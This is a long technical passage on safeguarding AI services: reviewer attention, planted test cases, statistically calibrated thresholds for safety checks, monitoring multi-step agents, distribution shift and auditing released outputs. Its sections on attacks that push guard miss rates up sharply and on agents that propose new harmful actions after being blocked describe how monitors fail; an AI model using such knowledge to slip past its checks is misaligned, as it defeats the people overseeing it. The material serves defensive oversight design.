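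Airports test screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. An AI service could similarly plant known harmful outputs in the review queue, as long as approving one has no effect, as in Anthropic's trial. With about 400 planted cases, the team could measure a recognition rate near 90% to within 3 percentage points. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use accuracy records to monitor individual workers, so the team should agree beforehand how the results will be used.

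Planting cases may also improve detection, because reviewers then see harms more often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding 50 planted targets to 150 real trials raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another, detection didn't improve for a type of target that never appeared among the planted ones. Planting only destructive commands therefore probably wouldn't help reviewers spot leaked passwords.

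Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting targets with using a second reader at equal workload. Planting targets led to more detections but also more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets. Each experiment had only 14 main observers. A safety team might accept more false alarms in exchange for more detections if missing a harm is much worse than wrongly blocking an output.

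Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every case, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that nothing was there. It may be better to tell reviewers which planted harms they caught or missed, without confirming every harmless approval.

Planted cases also take up review time. By the earlier queue calculation, adding 10 an hour to the 100 real escalations would make 36% of reviews late with four reviewers. The service would need a fifth reviewer or have to escalate fewer real outputs.

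### Second readers, batches and routine approvals

A second reviewer could check everything that the first one passes. In the invented service, this would take about 186 minutes of reviewer time each hour and catch at most 0.8 more harms. That is one harm per 230 minutes of review, compared with one per 28 minutes for first reviews. In practice it would catch fewer, because people tend to miss the same things. Becker and colleagues describe mixed laboratory results on whether second readers reduce misses of rare targets. In the Norwegian data, a single radiologist flagged on average 87.4% of the cancers that the two radiologists found between them, so the second reading was clearly useful there. Because second reviews take so much time for each harm they catch, a service might reserve them for its most severe kinds of harm.

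Reviewing outputs in batches takes no extra staff time. The English experts called back more healthy women at the start of a session than later on, so frequent interruptions might cause more false alarms. Backmann and colleagues report false alarms in 11.7% of readings done singly and 3.5% of those in batches of more than 120. However, the single cases were also about 13 times as likely to be true detections, which suggests that staff had picked out suspicious ones to read singly. A service could batch edits that are easy to reverse, but not commands that an agent is waiting to run.

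Moving routine approvals to a model reduces the load most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to people, and that Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Outside the trial, Anthropic also has data on real sessions that its safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

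People who rarely review anything may lose the skill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a share of decisions for people so that they stay in practice.

### Decisions to keep with people

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the trial, which is a lot if one of them could destroy a company's data. A person can also find out things that aren't in the session, such as whether another team still needs a database. Someone also has to answer for the decision, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an AI can't do that.

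The value of this review depends heavily on the reviewer's attention. Suppose auto mode passes a database change that has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm, and checking it takes 10 minutes. If the reviewer recognises 5% of such harms, about the share of auto mode's misses that the testers caught, the review averts an expected 0.5 units of harm per minute. If the reviewer recognises 60%, it averts 6 units per minute. The reviewer should therefore see the whole change and its effects on the data, rather than just the last of 50 commands. They also need the authority to stop the agent or undo its actions, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject the next command can't fix a problem that began several commands earlier.

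## Setting a threshold that bounds missed harms

The invented service's fast check misses 20% of harmful outputs, but a team running a real service wouldn't know that figure. They would only know how many labelled harmful examples the check missed in a test. They can hold back a set of such examples, called the *calibration set*, and use it to choose a threshold that provably keeps the miss rate below a target, whatever the distribution of the scores. The proof assumes that these examples and future harmful outputs are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

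### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee that a check misses at most 5% of harms may hold only on average. If many teams each collected a calibration set and used it to choose a threshold, their miss rates would average at most 5%, but some teams would do worse. A stronger guarantee includes a confidence level. At 95% confidence, at most 1 team in 20 would have a miss rate above 5%. Neither guarantee covers any particular output, and a check with a 5% miss rate may still miss one unusual kind of harm every time.

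A team can narrow this gap by calibrating separately for each kind of harm. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for the fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Each role that a field can play gets its own threshold and its own limit on violations, and high-risk roles that can't support a separate guarantee share one. The drawback is that every group needs its own examples.

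The meaning of a percentage limit also depends on its denominator. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, limits the harmful actions an agent carries out as a share of all actions, with 1% as an example limit. Only 0.1% of outputs in the invented service are harmful, so the service would meet that limit without any checks. The guarantees below apply to the miss rate unless stated otherwise.

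### The *k*-th lowest score

Suppose the calibration set contains *n* harmful outputs. The team runs the fast check on them, sorts the scores, sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest, and flags every output that scores at least that much. When a new harmful output arrives, it and the calibration examples make *n* + 1 harmful outputs. Because they are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have the lowest score, the highest, or any rank in between. The check misses it only if it ranks among the *k* lowest, so

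chance of a miss ≤ *k* / (*n* + 1)

With 199 examples and *k* = 10, this is 10/200, or 5%.

The argument works for any check, however bad, but calibration does not control the false alarm rate. If the scores were random, the threshold at the 10th lowest would still miss about 5% of harmful outputs, but it would also flag about 95% of harmless ones.

The 5% is an average over calibration sets. To find the confidence level, consider the ideal threshold, below which exactly 5% of all harmful outputs score. The team's threshold is too high if fewer than *k* of their examples fall below the ideal one. Each example does so with probability 5%, so this is a coin-tossing problem. For a target miss rate *α*,

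chance that the true miss rate exceeds *α* = sum over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1 of C(*n*, *j*) × *α*^*j* × (1 − *α*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* examples from *n*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the same formula in mirror image, for limiting false alarms. With *n* = 199 and *k* = 10, the chance of exceeding 5% is 46%, so the team might as well toss a coin. At *k* = 6 it is 6.4%, and at *k* = 5 it is 2.7%. For 95% confidence the team therefore has to use the 5th lowest score, which misses 2.5% on average and raises more false alarms than the 10th would.

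The strictest choice is *k* = 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest score in the set. The formula then reduces to (1 − *α*)^*n*. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) derives from this the smallest sample that can support a given guarantee. That size is log *δ* / log(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *δ* is the tolerated chance of failure (5% for 95% confidence). According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), if the sample is too small for *k* = 1, no other *k* will work.

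| Miss rate at most | Harmful examples needed, on average | Harmful examples needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

These minimums are uncomfortable because a single example with an unusually low score sets the threshold for the whole service. With more examples, the team can bring the average miss rate closer to the target. At 95% confidence and a 5% target, the average miss rate is 1.7% with 59 examples, 2.5% with 199, and 4.2% with about 2,000.

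The same arithmetic can test a threshold the team has already chosen. If the threshold misses none of 59 new harmful examples, the team can state with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of harmful outputs, since a threshold with a higher miss rate would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time.

The range of about 9% to 30% given earlier for auto mode's miss rate comes from a similar calculation. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed about 9 of 52 actions. If the true miss rate were 30%, a sample of that size would contain 9 or fewer misses about 3% of the time. If it were 9%, the sample would contain 9 or more misses about 4% of the time. With 95% confidence, one could claim only that auto mode misses at most about 28% of such actions.

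The guarantee fails if the team looks at the missed examples, rewrites the classifier's instructions and calibrates again on the same set, because the check will then do better on those examples than on new outputs. Yu and Liu require three separate sets: one for training, one for choosing the candidate thresholds and one that the team uses only once, for the guarantee. Teams with few harmful examples will probably find this the hardest rule to keep.

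### Conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test

*Conformal risk control* extends the *k*-th lowest score to harms of different sizes. Each harmful example has a loss between 0 and 1 if the check misses it. A leaked password might count as 1 and an insulting reply as 0.1. The team chooses the highest threshold at which

(total loss on the calibration examples + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new output. If every miss counts as a loss of 1, then with 199 examples and a 5% target, the threshold can allow 9 misses, so it is again set at the 10th lowest score. The guarantee holds on average, and only if raising the threshold never reduces the loss on any example.

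Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied the average version and a high-confidence version to monitors that read an answer as the model writes it. They know of no earlier monitor for language models with a guarantee on its miss rate. They tested that guarantee on mathematical solutions, where a wrong answer counted as a "harm" and a separate model scored each step. Both versions kept the miss rate at its target, but low targets caused many false alarms.

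The number depends on the score. In a related test that fixed the false alarm rate near 30% instead, monitors using the separate model caught more than 90% of wrong answers. Monitors using the writing model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half. The guarantee was valid for both scores.

*Learn-then-Test* drops the requirement that the loss move in one direction as the threshold changes. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a set of hypothesis tests, one for each candidate threshold. Each test assumes that the threshold's risk exceeds the target, and the team may use only thresholds whose tests reject this assumption.

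The more thresholds are tested, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck, so the tests need a correction. The simplest divides the tolerated chance of failure by the number of candidates. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a target error rate of 10%, 90% confidence and 200 candidates. A threshold that lets through no errors then needs 73 accepted examples to pass, compared with 22 if it were the only candidate.

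The choice of statistical bound matters even more. Zhou and Wang calculate that Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, would need 380 examples, while the exact binomial calculation needs 73. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure.

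### Guarantees about what the system releases

Some guarantees limit selective risk, the error rate among the outputs the system decides without escalation. This rate can rise or fall as the threshold changes. If the system releases 10 outputs and 1 is harmful, the rate is 10%. Releasing an eleventh, harmless output lowers it to 9.1%, and a twelfth, harmful one raises it to 16.7%. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original rule can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that behave this way.

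Angelopoulos's solution is to measure how much the chosen threshold depends on any single example. Sort the examples by score, leave out one at a time, choose the threshold again, and let *K* be the largest number of places that it moves. The average selective risk is then at most

target + 2 × max(target, 1 − target) × (average *K*) / (*n* + 1)

With a target of 5%, 999 examples and an average *K* of 3, the addition is 0.57 percentage points. *K* is usually small when the score ranks errors well, but the team has to estimate it by resampling the data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. For rare harms the addition is too large. The invented service, for example, has a selective risk of 0.02%, and with *K* = 3 the team would need about 30,000 examples to bring the addition down to 0.02 percentage points.

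Selecting which outputs to accept can also make calibration examples and new outputs no longer exchangeable, because the accepted outputs aren't a random sample. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) avoids this by including the new output, without its label, when choosing which outputs to accept. The calibration examples and the new output then go through the same selection, so those accepted remain exchangeable.

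This method gives an exact average guarantee, but the system has to recompute the thresholds for every output. A variant computes them only once and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It performed almost identically to the exact method on two benchmarks. The exact method needs at least 19 accepted calibration examples for a limit of 5%, and at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%.

Yu and Liu add a limit on escalation. Their certificate gives an upper bound on selective risk and lower bounds on coverage and the overall value of using the system, all of which hold together at one confidence level. If no candidate threshold meets the targets, the procedure returns "infeasible". On one image benchmark, it certified coverage 22 points higher than a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but the simpler method did better on another.

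Selective risk is awkward to certify for a safety check. In the invented service, a selective risk of 0.02% corresponds to a miss rate of 20%. To show with 95% confidence that selective risk is no higher than that, the team would have to label about 14,800 released outputs and find no harm in any of them. To guarantee directly that the miss rate is at most 20%, the team would need 14 harmful examples, none of them missed. Finding 14 in ordinary traffic would mean labelling about 14,000 outputs, so the two approaches take similar work if all the examples come from traffic. But harmful examples can also come from incident logs or deliberate testing, if the team is willing to assume that these resemble the harms in real traffic.

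### When the target doesn't fit the budget

In the invented service, a threshold that flags 100 outputs an hour misses 20% of harms, and one that flags 1,000 misses 5%. Reviewers have time for only 100. No method of calibration can give this fast check both a miss rate of at most 5% and an escalation rate of at most 1%. Calibration makes the conflict slightly worse, because the safety margin in the threshold requires more escalations. With 199 examples and 95% confidence, the team would aim for an average miss rate of 2.5%, and the check would flag more than 1,000 outputs an hour.

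Kotte calculates how much any system has to abstain, even with a perfect score. If a share *μ* of all outputs are wrong and at most a share *α* of released outputs may be, then

escalation rate ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

Even a perfect score, which escalates only wrong outputs, has to escalate enough of them to bring the error rate among the remaining outputs down to the limit. For one language model that picked out names in news text with an error rate of 24%, a 10% limit means escalating at least 15.6% of its outputs. Teams can compute this minimum before doing any calibration.

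When harms are rare, a perfect score would escalate very few outputs. It would need to escalate only 8 an hour to reduce the harmful share from 0.1% to the service's selective risk of 0.02%. The real check escalates 100 an hour because of false alarms. A service in this position gains most from a better score. It can also buy more review, accept a higher miss rate, or automatically block the highest-scoring outputs so that reviewers have time for lower-scoring ones.

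In the earlier cascade, adding a stronger model between the fast check and the reviewers cut the flagged outputs from 1,000 to 88. That fits the review budget, but the stronger model let through an average of one harmful output every two hours, so the two automatic checks together missed 10% of harmful outputs. A 5% guarantee for the fast check alone would still be true, but it would understate the share of harmful outputs the service misses.

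### From one check to the whole system

Harms can get through in three ways, and each needs its own limit. Suppose the team has shown that the fast check misses at most 5% of harms, that at most 1% of escalated harms are reviewed too late, and that reviewers wrongly pass at most 10% of the harms they see. The system then stops at least 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 84.6% of harms and misses at most 15.4%. This holds even if errors at different stages are correlated, as long as each rate is measured on harms that reached that stage.

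If the team instead tested reviewers on harmful examples in general, including ones the fast check would have missed, it should add the two stages' limits, which gives 16%. The sum is slightly pessimistic, but it is safe however much their errors overlap. Guarantees that hold on average can also be added, if each covers all harmful outputs.

The chances that each limit is wrong also add up. If each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. For 95% overall, each needs 98.3%, which raises the minimum number of examples for a 5% limit from 59 to 80. The team must also allow for sampling error in the reviewers' test. If the reviewers miss 40 of 400 planted harms, the upper limit on their miss rate at 98.3% confidence is about 14%, which raises the limit for the whole system from 15.4% to about 19%.

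The team should set the limit on lateness using the busiest hours it expects, not a monthly average. The limit should also cover harmful outputs specifically, which will wait less than others if reviewers check high-scoring outputs first.

### A certificate that blocks everything

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray uses the best possible ROC curve, described earlier, to find the smallest share of harmless actions that a guard must block at each tolerated miss rate. Ray therefore recommends stating the requirement as a point on the curve's axes, such as missing at most 5% of harmful actions while blocking at most 10% of harmless ones. The area under a model's ROC curve isn't enough to tell whether the model meets that requirement.

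Calibration with the *k*-th lowest score guarantees a limit on the miss rate but not a position on this curve. With too few harmful examples, the only threshold that guarantees the limit blocks everything. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. Half the examples were used for calibration, including 17 or 18 harmful ones, but a 5% limit needs at least 19, so all 23 judges had to block everything.

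At a 10% limit on missed harms, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Better judges can meet the same limit while blocking fewer harmless actions. On a separate set of 60 tool calls with the same limit, a judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of harmless actions and one with 7 billion blocked 3%. These sets are too small to rank judges reliably, but they show how a guard could have a low miss rate and still be useless because it blocks too many harmless actions. A threshold that sends everything to a slow check would have the equivalent problem.

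Ray also shows that blocking can change what the agent does next. Two agents might behave identically until an action is blocked, after which one stops and the other proposes a new harmful action. Recordings made without blocking would look the same for both, although the second agent needs a guard that keeps checking and will wrongly block more actions. So no analysis of such recordings can always predict how well a guard will work once it is switched on.

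To see whether this happens, Ray reran an agent on 949 tasks containing attacks, with and without guards. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of tasks without a guard and in 0.4% with a strict guard that blocked 78% of tool calls. That guard also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 25% to 18%. With a milder guard that blocked 12% of calls, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of tasks, but the difference from having no guard could be due to chance.

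In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, the milder guard stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the guard on. Ray takes these 22 as proof that blocking changes what the agent does, though some may be ordinary variation between runs. A team should measure the miss rate again with blocking on, because a calibration set from unguarded sessions was collected under conditions that no longer apply.

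### Errors over many steps

An agent that takes 20 harmful steps gives the check 20 chances to miss. If it misses each with an independent probability of 5%, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If only one in ten of the 20 steps is harmful, at random, the chance of missing at least one harmful step is 9.5%. This assumes that misses are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the check either understands what the agent is doing or doesn't, its misses will occur together, and the chance of missing at least one of 20 harmful steps could be as low as 5%.

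How much a missed step matters depends on the harm. If every step does damage, as with 20 separate leaks, one miss is a failure. If the agent must complete all 20 steps to cause harm, catching any one of them may be enough, so more steps mean more chances to stop it.

Ray's simplest guarantee for a session divides the allowed chance of any missed harm by the number of steps. To keep that chance below 5% over 20 steps, the check's miss rate must be at most 0.25% at each step, which takes at least 399 harmful examples even for a guarantee that holds only on average. This method works however misses at different steps are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they tend to occur together.

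Alternatively, the team can calibrate on whole sessions. Each harmful session gets the score of its lowest-scoring harmful step, the one the check is most likely to miss, and the team applies the *k*-th lowest rule to those scores. However long the sessions are, 19 harmful ones are enough to keep the share with a missed harmful step to 5% on average, and 59 are enough to keep it to 5% with 95% confidence. This requires the sessions to be exchangeable as wholes, which they won't be if next month's agents work for 200 steps instead of 20.

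### When traffic changes

Zhou and Wang tested how often such guarantees fail, using simulated data and detectors for faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images. Each detector could decline to decide, and the limit applied to its error rate on the inputs it did decide. They compared proper certificates with the common shortcut of picking the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the calibration data is within the limit.

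With 200 simulated calibration examples and a 5% limit, the shortcut exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, because it tends to select thresholds that met the limit on the calibration data by chance. The certified methods never exceeded their limits in 2,700 simulated runs in which calibration and test data came from the same source. They achieved this by deciding fewer inputs, and with weak detectors they decided almost none.

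Zhou and Wang then calibrated on three simulated groups and tested on three others. The certified methods were supposed to exceed their limits in at most 10% of trials, but they did so in 9% to 30%. When the same groups appeared in both calibration and test data, the methods exceeded their limits in at most 1% of trials, so the excess didn't come from an error in the mathematics.

The failures came from particular groups. One test held back images from three of seven image generators. The detector never exceeded its 20% limit when at most one of the three hardest generators was held back, and always exceeded it when all three were. For an AI service, the equivalent would be a kind of harm that was missing from the calibration set and that the fast check detects poorly.

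One remedy is to calculate a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In the simulations, this reduced failures to between 0% and 7%. At a 10% limit, however, it also reduced the share of inputs decided from 62% to 2%. It provides no guarantee for unseen groups. The simulations used simple detectors on two kinds of signal, so the percentages won't carry over to language models, though the mechanism should.

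Reweighting works when the mix of known kinds of harm changes. Suppose 80% of the harmful calibration examples are commands and 20% are medical advice, but the two are now equally common. Each command then counts as 0.625 of an example and each piece of medical advice as 2.5. The estimate becomes less precise, with 200 reweighted examples giving about as much precision as 128 unweighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a kind of harm that has no calibration examples, or with one whose cases no longer resemble those examples.

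Adaptive thresholds become stricter when too many harms get through and relax when few do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a method of this type that controls long-run risk without assumptions about the traffic. But a limit on the long-run average still allows many harms in one week if a cautious month follows, and later caution doesn't undo serious harms such as a deleted database. Adjusting the threshold also requires knowing which released outputs were harmful, and this information is often unavailable.

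Kotte tested both fixed and adaptive thresholds by calibrating language models on one dataset and running them on another. Error rates exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers with a fixed threshold, and also with every adaptive setting tried. The adaptive result may not generalize, because errors in Kotte's published formula lower the score an output needs for release, when they should raise it to control risk. The adaptive version did cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually.

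Kotte's more useful result is a running test that withdraws approval when the evidence no longer supports the limit. The test certified none of the 16 transfers, and it still released 65% to 97% of outputs on data where the limit was achievable. But it requires the true answer for every output, which a service that reviews 1% of its outputs doesn't have.

A new model changes the traffic even if users' requests stay the same. Its harmful outputs may look different, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A team should therefore recalibrate on the new model's outputs before relying on the old limit. It should also recalibrate when the fast check changes, because the old and new scores aren't comparable.

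### People who choose inputs afterwards

An attacker who looks for inputs that the check misses breaks exchangeability. Ray measures the damage as a margin, the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker with a given amount of influence can cause. If the guarantee allows a 5% chance of a missed harm over 20 steps and the margin is 1 percentage point per step, the limit under attack is 5% + 20 × 1% = 25%.

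If the margin is known, the team can subtract it from the allowed miss rate before calibrating. The check is allowed to miss 0.25% at each step, so with a margin of 0.1 percentage points the team would calibrate to 0.15%. With a margin of 0.25 points or more, the team can keep the guarantee only with a threshold that blocks everything.

Measured margins are far larger than that. A single attack, fixed in advance, raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. On the set of 60 tool calls, a judge that Ray had calibrated to miss at most 10% missed 3.7% of ordinary harmful actions and 88.9% under the strongest attack tried. These figures are lower limits because a better attack may exist, and subtracting a margin is valid only if no attack can exceed it.

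A calibrated threshold is therefore good evidence about agents that overreach or make mistakes in familiar ways, but almost none about a determined opponent. A team that expects opponents should have people attack the system after fixing the threshold, and separately report how often the attacks succeed.

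## Learning and auditing when only reviewed outputs have labels

Setting a threshold requires labelled examples of harmful outputs, but a running service only gets labels for the outputs that reviewers see. It releases the rest based on the fast check's score alone. If the fast check gives low scores to some kind of harm, the service keeps releasing outputs with that harm and never collects the labels that would reveal the mistake.

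Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses bail as its main example. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court, so the records contain outcomes only for released defendants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, lending, financial auditing and content moderation.

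Selective labels also distort tests of a system. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that evaluating a model only on labelled cases can give biased results. In the invented service, reviewers see only outputs that the fast check flagged, so the fast check's miss rate on reviewed outputs is 0%, although its true miss rate is 20%.

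### How a lucky start becomes permanent

Suppose agents begin running a new kind of database script, 10% of which are harmful, and the service escalates any kind of output with an estimated harm rate above 5%. Reviewers check the first five scripts, and the service uses the share they found harmful as its estimate (called a plug-in estimate). There is a 59% chance that all five are harmless. The estimate is then 0%, so the service stops escalating these scripts and gets no more labels that could correct the estimate.

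If one of the five had been harmful, the estimate would also have been wrong, at 20%. But the service would have kept escalating scripts, and the new labels would have moved the estimate towards 10%. Continued review tends to correct an overestimate of harm in this way, but an underestimate can last forever if it leads the service to stop reviewing.

Saketos and colleagues ran a plug-in rule 100 times on the same set of mathematics questions, so the runs differed only by chance. The rule's loss exceeded that of the best possible policy by the equivalent of 11 to 10,658 wrong answers, depending on the run. The runs that sent the fewest questions to an expert generally did worst.

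The service should base its decisions on the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence. If all five reviewed scripts are harmless, the harm rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, so the service should keep escalating. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence level would take 59 harmless scripts in a row. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of such a run would be 0.2%.

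### A deferral rule that learns from its own reviews

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, by Saketos and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, builds this kind of pessimism into a complete rule for a system with a review queue. A language model answers each query and attaches one of several confidence levels. The system then either releases the answer or queues the query for expert review. The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start, and the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only after an expert has reviewed the deferred query.

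There are three costs: one for each wrong answer released, one for each review, and one for each period that a query waits. If *w* is the cost of a wrong answer and *a* is the model's accuracy at the current confidence level, the best policy is to defer when

*w*(1 − *a*) > *M*

where *M* is the marginal cost of deferral at the current queue length. It includes the review itself and the expected future cost of making the queue one query longer. *M* rises as the queue grows, so the system releases less reliable answers when experts are busy. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review 0.25 and each period of waiting 0.03, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each period. With these costs, the best policy never defers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even if nobody is waiting.

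The algorithm, KL-PBD, applies this rule with a pessimistic accuracy in place of the unknown *a*. For each confidence level, it takes the lowest accuracy *q* that satisfies

*n* × kl(observed accuracy, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*

where *n* is the number of labels received at that level and *T* is the total number of queries. The function kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly an accuracy of *q* would explain the observed one. When every reviewed answer was right, it equals −log *q*. With 100,000 queries, 10 right answers out of 10 give a pessimistic accuracy of only 25%. After 39 out of 39 it is 70%, enough to release the next answer at that level.

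A level with few labels therefore gets more reviews, which supply the missing labels. But the algorithm compares the expected loss from an error with *M*, so it explores less when the queue is long.

### What low regret means

*Regret* is the algorithm's expected total cost minus that of the best policy that knows every accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. Saketos and colleagues prove two upper bounds on KL-PBD's regret. If the accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below the point where the best decision changes, regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of queries. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries times the number of confidence levels. Increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to a million multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 and the square root by 10. A rule that never corrects a mistake would accumulate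 100 times the regret. They prove that no algorithm can do much better than these bounds in general.

The experiments used school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). A language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed determined its confidence, giving 21 levels. Each run had 100,000 queries.

On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated confidence as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant that performed best. On the mathematics questions, the same rule had 1.6 to 7 times as much regret as KL-PBD+ with the same models. With a third model, whose confidence on competition mathematics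 was nearly accurate, relying on confidence worked slightly better than learning. Ignoring the queue increased regret even more. Rules that learned but ignored waiting had at least 24 times the regret of KL-PBD+ in eight of the nine tests.

The model assumes that expert labels are always correct. Suppose 10% of some kind of medical advice is harmful and reviewers recognise 30% of those harms. The measured harm rate will then settle at 3%, however many labels the service collects. If the service only reviews advice with a measured harm rate above 5%, it will stop reviewing this kind.

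Low regret also doesn't limit how many harms are missed. In one synthetic test, the penalty for a review was higher than the penalty for a wrong answer. KL-PBD released every answer without review, and 32% were wrong, but its regret was zero because the best policy did the same.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) does set a cap. Its algorithm decides which patients to test for a disease and predicts the result for the rest. With high probability, the share of wrong predictions stays below the cap at all times, and the number of extra tests grows only with about the square root of the number of patients. These guarantees require error-free tests and a disease risk that follows a logistic model. Because the cap applies to errors as a share of all patients, a service with rare harms could again meet it without any checks.

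Pessimism also requires many reviews when harms are rare. By KL-PBD's formula, the system would need about 14,000 reviews of one kind of output, all finding no harm, to establish that less than 0.1% of that kind is harmful. Reviewers at the invented service would need 140 hours for each kind. Once the system starts releasing a kind of output without review, it stops getting labels for that kind, so it won't detect the change if a new model makes those outputs more dangerous.

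### Auditing released outputs

The direct solution is to review some outputs that the service has already released. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (Manapat) describes a harder version of the problem at the payments company Stripe. Stripe's models block payments that look fraudulent, which changes the outcomes Stripe sees, so it adds randomness to the live system to get unbiased data. A safety team can check a random sample of released outputs without having to release anything extra.

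The hypothetical service releases 9,900 unflagged outputs an hour, 2 of them harmful. If reviewers audit 10 of these at random every hour and recognise every harm, they will find one about every 500 hours on average. The team can find harms faster by auditing the outputs that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose half of the missed harms are among the 495 outputs an hour that scored just under the threshold. Auditing 10 of those an hour would find one about every 50 hours.

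These audits no longer represent all released outputs, but the team can correct for that with *inverse-probability weighting*. Each harm found counts as 1 divided by the probability that the team would audit that output:

estimated missed harms = sum of 1 / (probability of audit) over the harms found

Suppose reviewers audit 5 outputs an hour near the threshold and 5 elsewhere. An output near the threshold has a 1 in 99 chance of being audited, so each harm found there counts as 99. Elsewhere the chance is 1 in 1,881, so each harm counts as 1,881. After 2,000 hours, the team might have found 20 harms near the threshold and 1 elsewhere. The estimated total is 20 × 99 + 1,881 = 3,861, close to the true 4,000. Without this weighting, the estimated harm rate would be 21 in 20,000, which is five times too high. The method works only if the service records each output's audit probability when it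 draws the sample.

The best split depends on whether the team wants to find harms or count them.

| Audits an hour near the threshold | Audits an hour elsewhere | Hours to find one harm | Standard error of the count after 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (uniform) | 9.5 | 495 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 204 | 42% |
| 5 | 5 | 94 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 61 | 77% |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | No valid count |

Splitting audits evenly between outputs near the threshold and all other outputs gives as precise a count of harms as uniform auditing, and auditors find harms five times as often. Putting more than half of the audits near the threshold makes the count less reliable, because a rare harm found elsewhere then changes it a lot.

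Outputs at every score still need some audits. If a new kind of harm appeared 50 times an hour with very low scores, audits near the threshold would never find it, while 5 audits an hour elsewhere would find a case in about 37 hours. Even if 2,500 audits away from the threshold find nothing, the harm rate there could still be as high as 3/2,500, or 0.12%, at 95% confidence, which would be 11 harms an hour. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses this "rule of three" to plan audits of labels produced by AI. Where a pilot found no errors, it sets the error rate to 3 divided by the number of cases checked, because entering zero would leave the least understood groups with almost no audits.

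### Audits at Pinterest and Meta

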